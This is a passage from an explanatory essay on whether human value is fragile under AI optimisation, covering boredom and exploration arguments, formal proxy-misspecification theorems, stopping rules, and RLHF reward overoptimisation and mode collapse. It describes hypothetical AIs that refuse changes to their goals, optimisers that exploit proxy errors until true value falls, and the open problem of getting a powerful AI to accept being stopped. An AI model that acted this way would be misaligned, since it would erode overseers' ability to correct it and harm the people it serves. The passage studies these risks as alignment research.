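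A defender of the thesis can answer that people share bodies, genes and a type of brain, whereas an AI might have much stranger values. That is a good reason to expect values to differ more between humans and an AI than between two humans. But it doesn't establish how large the difference has to be before nearly all value disappears, and the stronger versions of the thesis depend on that.

### Would a capable AI explore anyway?

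Boredom is useful because it encourages exploration. An animal that never tries anything new may miss a better source of food, and a recommender that never explores can overlook a user's tastes. So perhaps any capable AI would come to dislike repetition, whether or not its designers included boredom.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in 2009. He and Nate Soares answer it at greater length in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about superintelligence. Their answer depends on the difference between instrumental value, which something has as a means to an end, and terminal value, which it has for its own sake. Exploration has instrumental value for almost any goal, but only while the expected discoveries are worth the resources it uses. People also enjoy novelty for its own sake, so they still want it after they have found the best option.

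Their example is an AI that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend its first million years and one galaxy, a billionth of its resources, trying every plausible recipe without repeating any. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it had found and eat only that forever.

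A small calculation shows why the share is so low. Suppose an AI will eat N cheesecakes, and the quality of each new recipe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it tries m recipes and then repeats the best, its expected total enjoyment is

m/2 + (N − m) × m/(m + 1)

The first term is the average enjoyment during the trials, and m/(m + 1) is the expected quality of the best recipe found. The total is highest when m is about √(2N), so the share of the future spent on new recipes shrinks as N grows. With 1,000 cheesecakes, the AI should try 44 recipes, or 4.4% of the total. With a million, it should try about 1,413, or 0.14%.

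In this example, the predicted loss also comes suddenly, after the cheesecake eater has produced enormous variety. If a powerful AI followed this pattern, the variety people saw in its early years would be weak evidence about what came later.

The reply works best if the AI has no serious rivals. If competitors kept changing the environment, new discoveries would keep being useful, and the AI might always have a reason to explore. The existence of such competitors would challenge the premise that one optimiser controls nearly everything. But the AI would still explore only where it gained an advantage, for example by endlessly researching better weapons, so its exploration would not necessarily preserve what people like about novelty.

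Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely explore only as a means to other goals, though they do not consider this certain. They allow that large language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence alone would not lead an AI to reject endless repetition as pointless and rewrite its goals. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It could correctly predict that, after adopting human-like happiness as a goal, it would be glad of the change. It would still refuse, because it would judge the change by its present goal and predict fewer cubes. Most people would likewise refuse a pill that made them obsessed with titanium cubes, even if they knew they would be grateful afterwards.

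The argument that human value is fragile is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence alone guarantees good values, but it does not settle whether developers could give an AI good values.

### Values that are nearly right

Yudkowsky's examples each leave out an entire value, such as boredom or consciousness. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the point that this is a very specific way of being slightly wrong. Grace compares it to forgetting the nostrils when describing a face. Someone listing features could easily make that mistake, but a machine-learning model trained on many pictures of faces usually would not. An AI that learned human values from examples might similarly get many details slightly wrong without leaving out a whole dimension.

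The objection has become more relevant since 2009, because developers now train AI on huge amounts of human writing, which includes many complaints about boredom. But a system can learn that people dislike repetition without acquiring the goal of avoiding it. Searching for extremes also causes problems. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of an image-recognition network, they often get noise instead of a recognisable object, even if the network classifies ordinary photographs well.

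Yet image generators trained on photographs produce convincing faces. They can do so because they aim for images that resemble their training data, rather than for the highest possible score on a measure of how face-like an image is. Whether nearly right values are good enough may therefore depend on how an AI uses them. Small errors may stay small if it imitates good human choices, but if it searches for whatever scores highest, it may find the places where the errors are largest.

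Grace also questions whether the errors would become permanent. If AI gains influence gradually, people can keep modifying it and changing what they use it for. The outcome then depends on whether they correct its values faster than it gains control. Grace regards this as an empirical question and is not convinced that the answer is bad. Even if some errors became permanent, people might still recognise the result as a wonderful future, though not the best possible.

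### Good futures that miss most of their potential

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that a wonderful future could still lack almost all the value of the best one.

They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of the best feasible future at 1. The "best feasible" future is one that goes better than 99.99% of possible cases. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, with many cultures to choose from, no war and very little suffering. They conclude that, on most plausible moral views, this future would score much lower than its intuitive value, which is well above 0.5.

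They argue in part that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. In one of their examples, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021. Without the third factor, the product would be 0.71, so that factor's low score reduces the value by 97%.

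Under this model, the loss can be severe even if no dimension disappears. But it is more gradual than "shatters" suggests. Raising the weak factor from 0.03 to 0.3 would raise the total from 0.021 to 0.21. Keeping diversity at or above 0.3 would preserve at least 30% of the value, if the other factors stayed the same.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a model in which a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them scores 0.48. These results depend on the factors being independent, but a society that protects freedom will probably also have more diversity, which would make high values more common.

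A civilisation could also score low because it is small. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation confined to the Milky Way might achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, even if life there were superb.

Placing an upper limit on value doesn't necessarily make a mostly great future easy to reach. Suppose that goods and bads count separately, each with the same limit, and that one star system of happy people gets halfway to the limit for goods. One star system of suffering then gets halfway to the limit for bads. A civilisation around 10²² stars would fall below 0.5 if just one of those systems were full of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only a narrow group of views on which a mostly great future is easy to achieve, and they think these views have serious problems.

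Forethought's sequel, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), argues that a great future is not necessarily unlikely just because it is a narrow target. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed for them. A narrow target is mainly a problem if nobody is aiming at it, and an AI that lacks one dimension of value is aiming at something else.

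Their conclusion is also less bleak than Yudkowsky's. He describes a future so dull that nobody would mourn its loss. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value must be barren or hollow. Our own world might achieve only that little even without its harm and pain. A future can lose 99% of its potential value and still contain billions of good lives, so the percentage alone doesn't show how good or bad that future is. The boredom scenario is bad even in absolute terms. If each replay of a good moment is worth a tenth less than the one before, the whole universe contains the equivalent of ten good moments.

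## Formal models of an objective with a missing part

The fragility thesis depends on premises about substitution, floors and control that Yudkowsky states only in words. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turns similar premises into a mathematical model, so one can change a single premise and calculate how much the loss changes.

In the model, a designer cares about several attributes, such as a website's revenue and the diversity of what it shows. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute, and each attribute has a minimum value. The designer's true value U increases with each attribute. A constraint function C, which also increases with each attribute, measures how many resources a state requires, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.

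The designer can't write down everything that matters, so they give the AI a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The AI then changes the world step by step, raising the proxy towards the highest value the constraint allows. The omitted dimensions are the attributes missing from the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "unmentioned".

### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their floors

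According to the paper's first theorem, if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there.

Suppose the proxy leaves out diversity, and a feed has settled at a state where diversity is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would free resources without changing the proxy score. Those resources could then raise something the proxy includes, such as clicks. This new state is possible and has a higher proxy score, so the original state was not the best one and the AI would not have settled there. The same reasoning applies to every other attribute the proxy leaves out.

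The AI doesn't need to dislike diversity for this to happen. It only needs another use for the resources that diversity takes up.

The theorem does not show that the final state is bad, since a floor may be high or an attribute may matter little. It also depends on the assumption that more diversity always leaves less for everything else. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that assumptions of this kind were "doing a lot of work".

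The assumption sometimes fails in recommenders. Engagement rose when YouTube re-ranked its home page for diversity, so diversity helped the proxy up to a point. A system that maximised long-term engagement would stop cutting diversity once further cuts reduced engagement, which could leave diversity above its minimum but below the level users would choose.

### A recommender with four attributes

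Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designer cares about ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D), and true value is their sum. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because the attributes are squared, each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while raising it from 9 to 10 uses 19.

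Revenue (A) is easy to measure and the quality of engagement (B) is harder to measure but possible, so the designer uses A + B as the proxy. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated this, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened when they used any other pair of attributes as the proxy.

The following calculations are not from the paper, but they use its constraint, with all four floors set to zero. The best state divides the budget equally, so each attribute is √(100/4) = 5 and the total is 20. If the proxy leaves out only diversity, diversity falls to 0 and the other three rise to √(100/3) = 5.77, for a total of 17.3, a loss of 13%. A proxy with only revenue and engagement quality gives a total of 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1, a loss of 29%, and one with only revenue gives 10, a loss of 50%.

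Diversity disappears in all these cases, but at least half of the value remains. The freed resources go to other attributes that count just as much per unit, which makes up for part of the loss.

The floors in this example cannot be below zero, because the theorems require C to rise with each attribute everywhere, and a sum of squares does so only above zero. Lowering diversity from 0 to −3, for instance, would use 9 units of the budget instead of freeing any, since (−3)² = 9.

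### When attributes cannot replace one another

Replacing the sum with a geometric mean changes how well one attribute can substitute for another, and leaves the budget, the proxy's omission and the optimiser as they were. This variation is also not from the paper. True value becomes

(A × B × C × D)^(1/4)

The best state still has all four attributes at 5, which gives a value of 5. But if diversity is 0, the product is 0 regardless of revenue or well-being.

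A floor above zero prevents the total loss. If diversity can't fall below f, the other three attributes each rise to √((100 − f²)/3). With a floor of 0.1, they reach 5.77, and the value is

(0.1 × 5.77³)^(1/4) = 2.09

which is 58% below the best state. With a floor of 2, they reach 5.66, the value is 4.36, and the loss is 13%. The table also includes the plain product, the form that Moorhouse and MacAskill used for the value of the future.

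| Floor for diversity | Loss if value is the sum | Loss if value is the geometric mean | Loss if value is the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 58% | 97% |
| 1 | 9% | 26% | 70% |
| 2 | 5% | 13% | 42% |

The optimiser makes the same choice in every column, so the size of the loss depends on the floor and on how well the other attributes can substitute for diversity. A low floor can mean losing nearly everything if they substitute badly, but the floor hardly matters if they substitute well.

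The product ranks all states in the same order as the geometric mean, but its losses are larger because the geometric mean takes the fourth root of the product, which reduces the differences. Someone who claims that an omission would destroy 97% of value, rather than 58%, is therefore making a claim about the scale as well as about which futures are better.

There are also intermediate cases between the sum and the geometric mean. Economists often combine goods with the formula

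[(A^ρ + B^ρ + C^ρ + D^ρ) / 4]^(1/ρ)

where ρ sets how easily one good replaces another. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives the same percentage losses as the sum, and as ρ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. If diversity falls to 0, the share of value that remains is 1.155 × 0.75^(1/ρ). That is 87% at ρ = 1, 65% at ρ = 0.5 and 6.5% at ρ = 0.1. The loss grows smoothly as substitution becomes harder, with no threshold at which value suddenly becomes fragile.

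### How the loss unfolds

The same example can show whether the loss is gradual. Suppose a hypothetical feed starts with a lot of diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might. The optimiser then raises revenue and engagement quality together at the expense of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value as a sum | True value as a geometric mean |
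|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 | 3.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 | 4.74 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 2.65 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 | 0 |

Under both definitions of value, optimising the proxy improves the feed at first, then makes it worse, slowly and then faster. The last step raises the proxy by only 1%, but it lowers the sum by 12% and reduces the geometric mean from about half its best value to zero.

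The value falls so steeply at the end because diversity and well-being, at a level of 1 each, use only 2 of the 100 units in the budget. Removing them barely raises the proxy score, but a strict maximiser does it anyway. A slightly weaker optimiser that stopped at 99% of the highest proxy score would keep much of the value.

### When the harm has no limit

With floors at zero, the worst possible state in the recommender example has a value of 0. The second theorem in the paper concerns cases where things can get much worse than that. A smaller example from the philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, is helpful here. The two attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the constraint is

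2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

With floors at zero, the optimiser lowers beauty to 0 and raises happiness to log₂ 19 = 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise to 4.32 and true value would be −5.68. If beauty could fall to −100, the optimiser would lower it that far, and true value would be −95.68. Happiness would still be 4.32, only 0.07 more than with floors at zero, because it can't exceed log₂ 20.

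Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when this must happen. Choose any level of value u, however low, any proxy that leaves something out, and any unmentioned attribute. If that attribute's floor is low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring true value down to u or below. This holds if and only if, for every u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

is compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and does not extend to infinity. Moving far enough in any direction then always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Neth's example meets the condition. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so if their total is to stay above u, neither can fall below u − 4.32.

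The proof resembles the first one. The set of states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the AI can lower the unmentioned attribute from its level in that state and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score further. Every state with a score that high must be worth less than u, because the score exceeds the maximum for states worth at least u.

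Neth also gives a case where the condition fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Reducing x by one unit allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. Leaving x out of the proxy therefore does no harm, however low x can go.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers considered the theorem close to a restatement of its own condition. In plain terms, moving arbitrarily far must do unlimited harm unless there is some way to move arbitrarily far without doing unlimited harm. But the condition does show that, in a particular case, someone would have to check whether trading away the omitted attribute eventually stops being worthwhile.

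### What compactness leaves out

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies fail.

The compactness condition is too weak because it guarantees harm only if a floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. In the happiness and beauty example with floors at zero, optimising happiness always ends at a true value of 4.25. The condition holds both for someone who starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, and ends up worse off, and for someone who starts with 2 of each, a total of 4, and ends up slightly better off.

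It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level. If nothing can be worse than 0, then every feasible state is worth at least 0, and those states extend downwards without end because the condition ignores the floors. Neth replaces x + y with

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks every state in the same order as before. Optimising happiness still leads to the same corner and still misses the best state, but compactness no longer holds. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover the geometric mean, even though that is the version of the recommender example in which one omission can destroy all the value.

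Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest true value. Optimising the proxy pushes all of those attributes to their floors, so it can't reach any of the best states. Neth compares this to bargaining over a fixed budget, where a fair settlement would give something to some of the parties absent from the negotiation.

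Actual Balance holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Publishing more papers of slightly lower significance might improve its research, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers could make up for it.

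The recommender meets both conditions when value is a sum. The invented starting point has a total of 17.6, and the best state without any diversity is worth 17.3, so leaving out diversity alone would end in a loss of only 1.4%. If the feed had started at a total of 15, the same optimisation would have improved it, because only Minimal Balance would hold.

Neth calls the gap between the best state and the outcome the ideal proxy loss, and the gap between the starting state and the outcome the actual proxy loss. The two losses in the happiness and beauty example are as follows.

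| Starting state | Starting value | Final value | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

The ideal loss also limits how much value is worth giving up to find and use the true objective. In this example, doing so would be better than optimising happiness alone if it meant sacrificing less than 2.40.

Confusing the actual loss with the ideal loss can make evidence about recommenders seem to conflict with claims about the far future. A holdback experiment compares two versions of a recommender, so it cannot show that both are far below the best possible system. Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that a wonderful future could miss nearly all its potential is about the ideal loss.

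Neth considers it an advantage that the two balance conditions require so little information about value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank. But neither condition can therefore determine the size of a loss. In Neth's example, the final state is 36% below the best one when value is x + y and 1.3% below it on the scale from 0 to 1, though both scales rank all states identically.

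### Objectives that mention everything

Adding the missing attribute to the proxy doesn't always solve the problem, because the proxy can still weight it wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates.

The paper's result concerns efficient states, in which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a true value of η or less if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less. In the paper's example, the objective of a restaurant's AI includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Depending on how the two are weighted, the AI's best plan may be to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

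In the four-attribute recommender, spending the whole budget on revenue is efficient. That state is worth 10 if value is measured as a sum and 0 if it is measured as a geometric mean, so a proxy that includes all four attributes could still lose half the value in the first case or all of it in the second. A smaller error, such as using a weighted sum that counts revenue more than the other three attributes, does less damage.

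| Weight of revenue | Loss if value is the sum | Loss if value is the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the others | 6% | 10% |
| 10 times the others | 36% | 65% |

Giving revenue ten times its correct weight does more harm than leaving out diversity if value is a sum, but less if value is a geometric mean. Doubling revenue's correct weight causes a modest loss in both cases, which supports Grace's point that slightly wrong values need not resemble values with a part missing.

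Cross and colleagues also prove that an AI's values can differ noticeably from human values in an arbitrarily small fraction of possible states and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Testers therefore can't rule out that outcome just by guaranteeing that the fraction is tiny. The proof takes human values and adds a very narrow spike that gives the highest score to the state people consider worst. A weak optimiser would probably never find the spike, but one with unlimited power would reach it.

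This is a precise version of the extremal Goodhart argument. But the paper emphasises that it proves only that such values exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and it describes the spike as not particularly natural.

### Updating the proxy

The theorems assume that the designer sets the proxy once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine what happens if the designer can watch the results and replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the AI off.

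In the worst case, even this is not enough. An AI might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the designer could react, so the only completely safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The AI is therefore assumed to be efficient, meaning it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for the ones it is optimising.

The designer then needs to know which attributes to mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value that a little more of it would add, divided by the resources it would use:

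sensitivity = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the recommender example with value as a sum, the sensitivity of attribute i is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest attributes have the highest sensitivity. At the invented starting point, sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality (both at 2) and 0.07 for diversity and well-being (both at 6.78). If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and values them as the designer does, small improvements in the proxy also improve true value. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore a good proxy at first. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and raising revenue and engagement quality further at the expense of the other two lowers total value.

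This guarantee applies only near the current state, so the AI must not change the world faster than the designer can respond. Even then, updating may not reach the best state. To ensure that it does, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine updating with a second restriction, under which the AI holds constant every attribute the proxy leaves out. At each update, the proxy includes only the most and the least sensitive attributes.

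Two updates are enough in the recommender example. The first proxy includes revenue, currently at 2, and diversity, at 6.78. They use 4 + 46 = 50 units of the budget, which is best divided by setting both to 5. This raises the total from 17.6 to 18.8. The second proxy does the same for engagement quality and well-being, raising the total to 20.

The AI removes nearly two units of diversity in the first step but stops there because the proxy includes diversity. With the fixed proxy of revenue and engagement quality, diversity would have kept falling to 0.

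Holding everything else constant would be hard in practice. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the proxy. To keep the height constant, the AI would have to keep cutting the tree.

Neth and that reviewer both raise the more basic objection that to calculate sensitivities, the designer has to know the true value function, or at least how it responds to each attribute. A designer who knew that could give the AI the true objective from the start. The convergence result doesn't explain how to choose a sequence of proxies from the information designers usually have, so it is best read as evidence that a sequence of incomplete proxies can succeed where any single one fails.

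### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding strategy, called chill optimisation. The designer builds the best available proxy, lets the AI optimise it, and stops when true value starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy and starts again. The designer needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling, and doesn't have to measure each attribute. The strategy may never reach the best state, but it avoids the long decline at the end.

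Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give another reason to limit optimisation. They measure how many bits of information about the designer's preferences a proxy contains, and prove that a highly capable AI needs a minimum number of bits to avoid catastrophe. This minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes less likely to be attainable.

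They argue that the requirement would be impossibly large in realistic cases, but this depends on the inputs. Suppose, in the simplest version of their model, that 1% of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of safety. The formula then gives a minimum of 2.3 million bits, about 0.3 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. Their conclusion holds only if safe outcomes are so rare that identifying one might take terabytes. The basic model also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

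Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even if the designer can communicate only a few bits, some combination of proxy and level of optimisation produces a better result than acting with no information. The AI has to start from harmless behaviour and change it only moderately in the direction the proxy favours. The theorem shows only that a suitable level exists, so the designer still has to find it.

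Stopping early can also reduce the reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes tests of a stopping rule in simulated environments. The rule prevented over-optimisation in every case, but its caution lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment.

Neth's version avoids that drawback only if the designer notices the turning point. This is difficult when effects are delayed, as they were in Facebook's two-year test of a ranking with fewer quality terms. Something unrelated might also make things worse, leading the designer to stop a useful system, or improve things enough to hide the system's harm. The approach also requires a powerful AI to let people stop it. Neth considers ensuring this easier than building an ideal proxy for every situation, but still an unsolved problem.

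Stopping the optimiser also does not undo earlier losses. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the off signal freezes the world in its current state. Given a new proxy, the AI can then move resources back to diversity, because the model lets it raise any attribute again if the budget allows. On the imaginary music service where 40 of 60 folk musicians quit after a ranking change, switching off the optimiser would keep the remaining 20 but would not bring the others back.

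## What happens to diversity under stronger optimisation: language models

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's imaginary optimiser can rearrange the whole world, while a recommender can only choose from what creators have already made. Language models, which write their own answers, fall between the two. Researchers can control how strongly training pushes them towards a goal and measure how much it has changed them.

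A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt and replies by drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text. During post-training, they teach it to imitate good examples (supervised fine-tuning) and then to write answers that people prefer. This last step often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted scores. The reward model scores one answer at a time, so variety across answers does not raise the score.

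### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for a metaphor about time, and the original model is equally likely to compare time to a river, a thief or a weaver. The reward model scores these answers 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. Moving any probability from the thief or the weaver to the river raises the average reward, so a model that maximises it always answers "river". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that plain reward maximisation unavoidably has this effect. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes this loss of diversity to the objective, not just to a lack of exploration.

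Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

Objective = average reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which Steck used to compare a list's genres with a user's history. Here it compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

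p₀(y) × exp[R(y) / β]

where p₀ is its original probability and R its reward. The last column of the table is 2 raised to the entropy in bits, so three equally likely answers count as 3.

| Penalty β | River | Thief | Weaver | Average reward | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.950 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% | 0.952 | 3.00 |
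| 0.1 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 0.966 | 2.77 |
| 0.03 | 81.7% | 15.4% | 2.9% | 0.989 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 1.000 | 1.04 |

Lowering the penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average reward by 3.5% and removes nearly all the variety. The change is smooth, but most of it happens while β is close to the size of the gaps between rewards. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly set β to 0.001. At that value, if two answers started out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

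*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, every answer the original model could give keeps some probability, but that probability can be too low to matter. With β at 0.01, the weaver appears about once in 22,000 answers.

Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If two answers have the same reward, the formula preserves their original ratio whatever the value of β, so a good answer that started out rare stays rare. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model had favoured. The formula does not predict that any run would settle on 2, so chance during training probably also affected the results.

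### When the true reward peaks and falls

A reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgement, and training can exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the larger model's labels for 90,000 pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

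They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. This produces a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R relative to the starting model followed these curves:

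Best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With both methods, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. According to the best-of-n formula, the gold reward is back at its starting level at twice the distance where it peaked. For reinforcement learning, this happens at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

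Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given distance and acted much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They also note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations produced very similar curves.

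The curves show the average quality of single answers, so they don't measure diversity. They also leave out any gap between what human raters choose and what people want, because the gold reward model defines what counts as good.

Later work found the same pattern in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data. In their model, the gain in true reward can't exceed

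σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Raising pM from a thousand to a million increases the maximum gain from data by only about 40%, and optimising beyond what the data support risks making answers worse. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

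Updating the proxy also helps, as it did in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × ln k to the final gold reward.

### Loss of diversity within one model

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts from models with 7 billion parameters. Compared with supervised fine-tuning alone, RLHF substantially reduced the variety among answers to the same prompt and had a smaller effect on variety across prompts. The RLHF models did better, however, on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

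Much of the loss can occur before training involves any reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning on average. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers), then reinforcement learning. A third, RL-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

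| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think was trained to imitate answers from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this probably caused its early loss of diversity. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already narrowed Think model on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost. Diversity therefore depends on the training data as well as the objective.

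RL-Zero's training may have changed the model little, so its 93% may not be evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless on its own. Its variants answered 49% to 61% of questions correctly on a school maths test, compared with 56% for the original model and 93% for Think.

Some of the lost variety was worthless because it consisted of different wrong answers. To exclude it, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. On prompts with strict formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on one set of programming tasks less than 10% did. They also cite Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs.

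The loss of diversity was large in creative writing, where there are no wrong answers to remove. The effective number of dissimilar stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The stories used a wider vocabulary but were more similar in meaning. A language-model judge preferred them to the original model's stories more than 97% of the time. But the judge compared single stories, so it could not detect any loss from having 16 similar ones.

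### Similarity between models

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions from real conversations, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto when asked for one about success and wealth.

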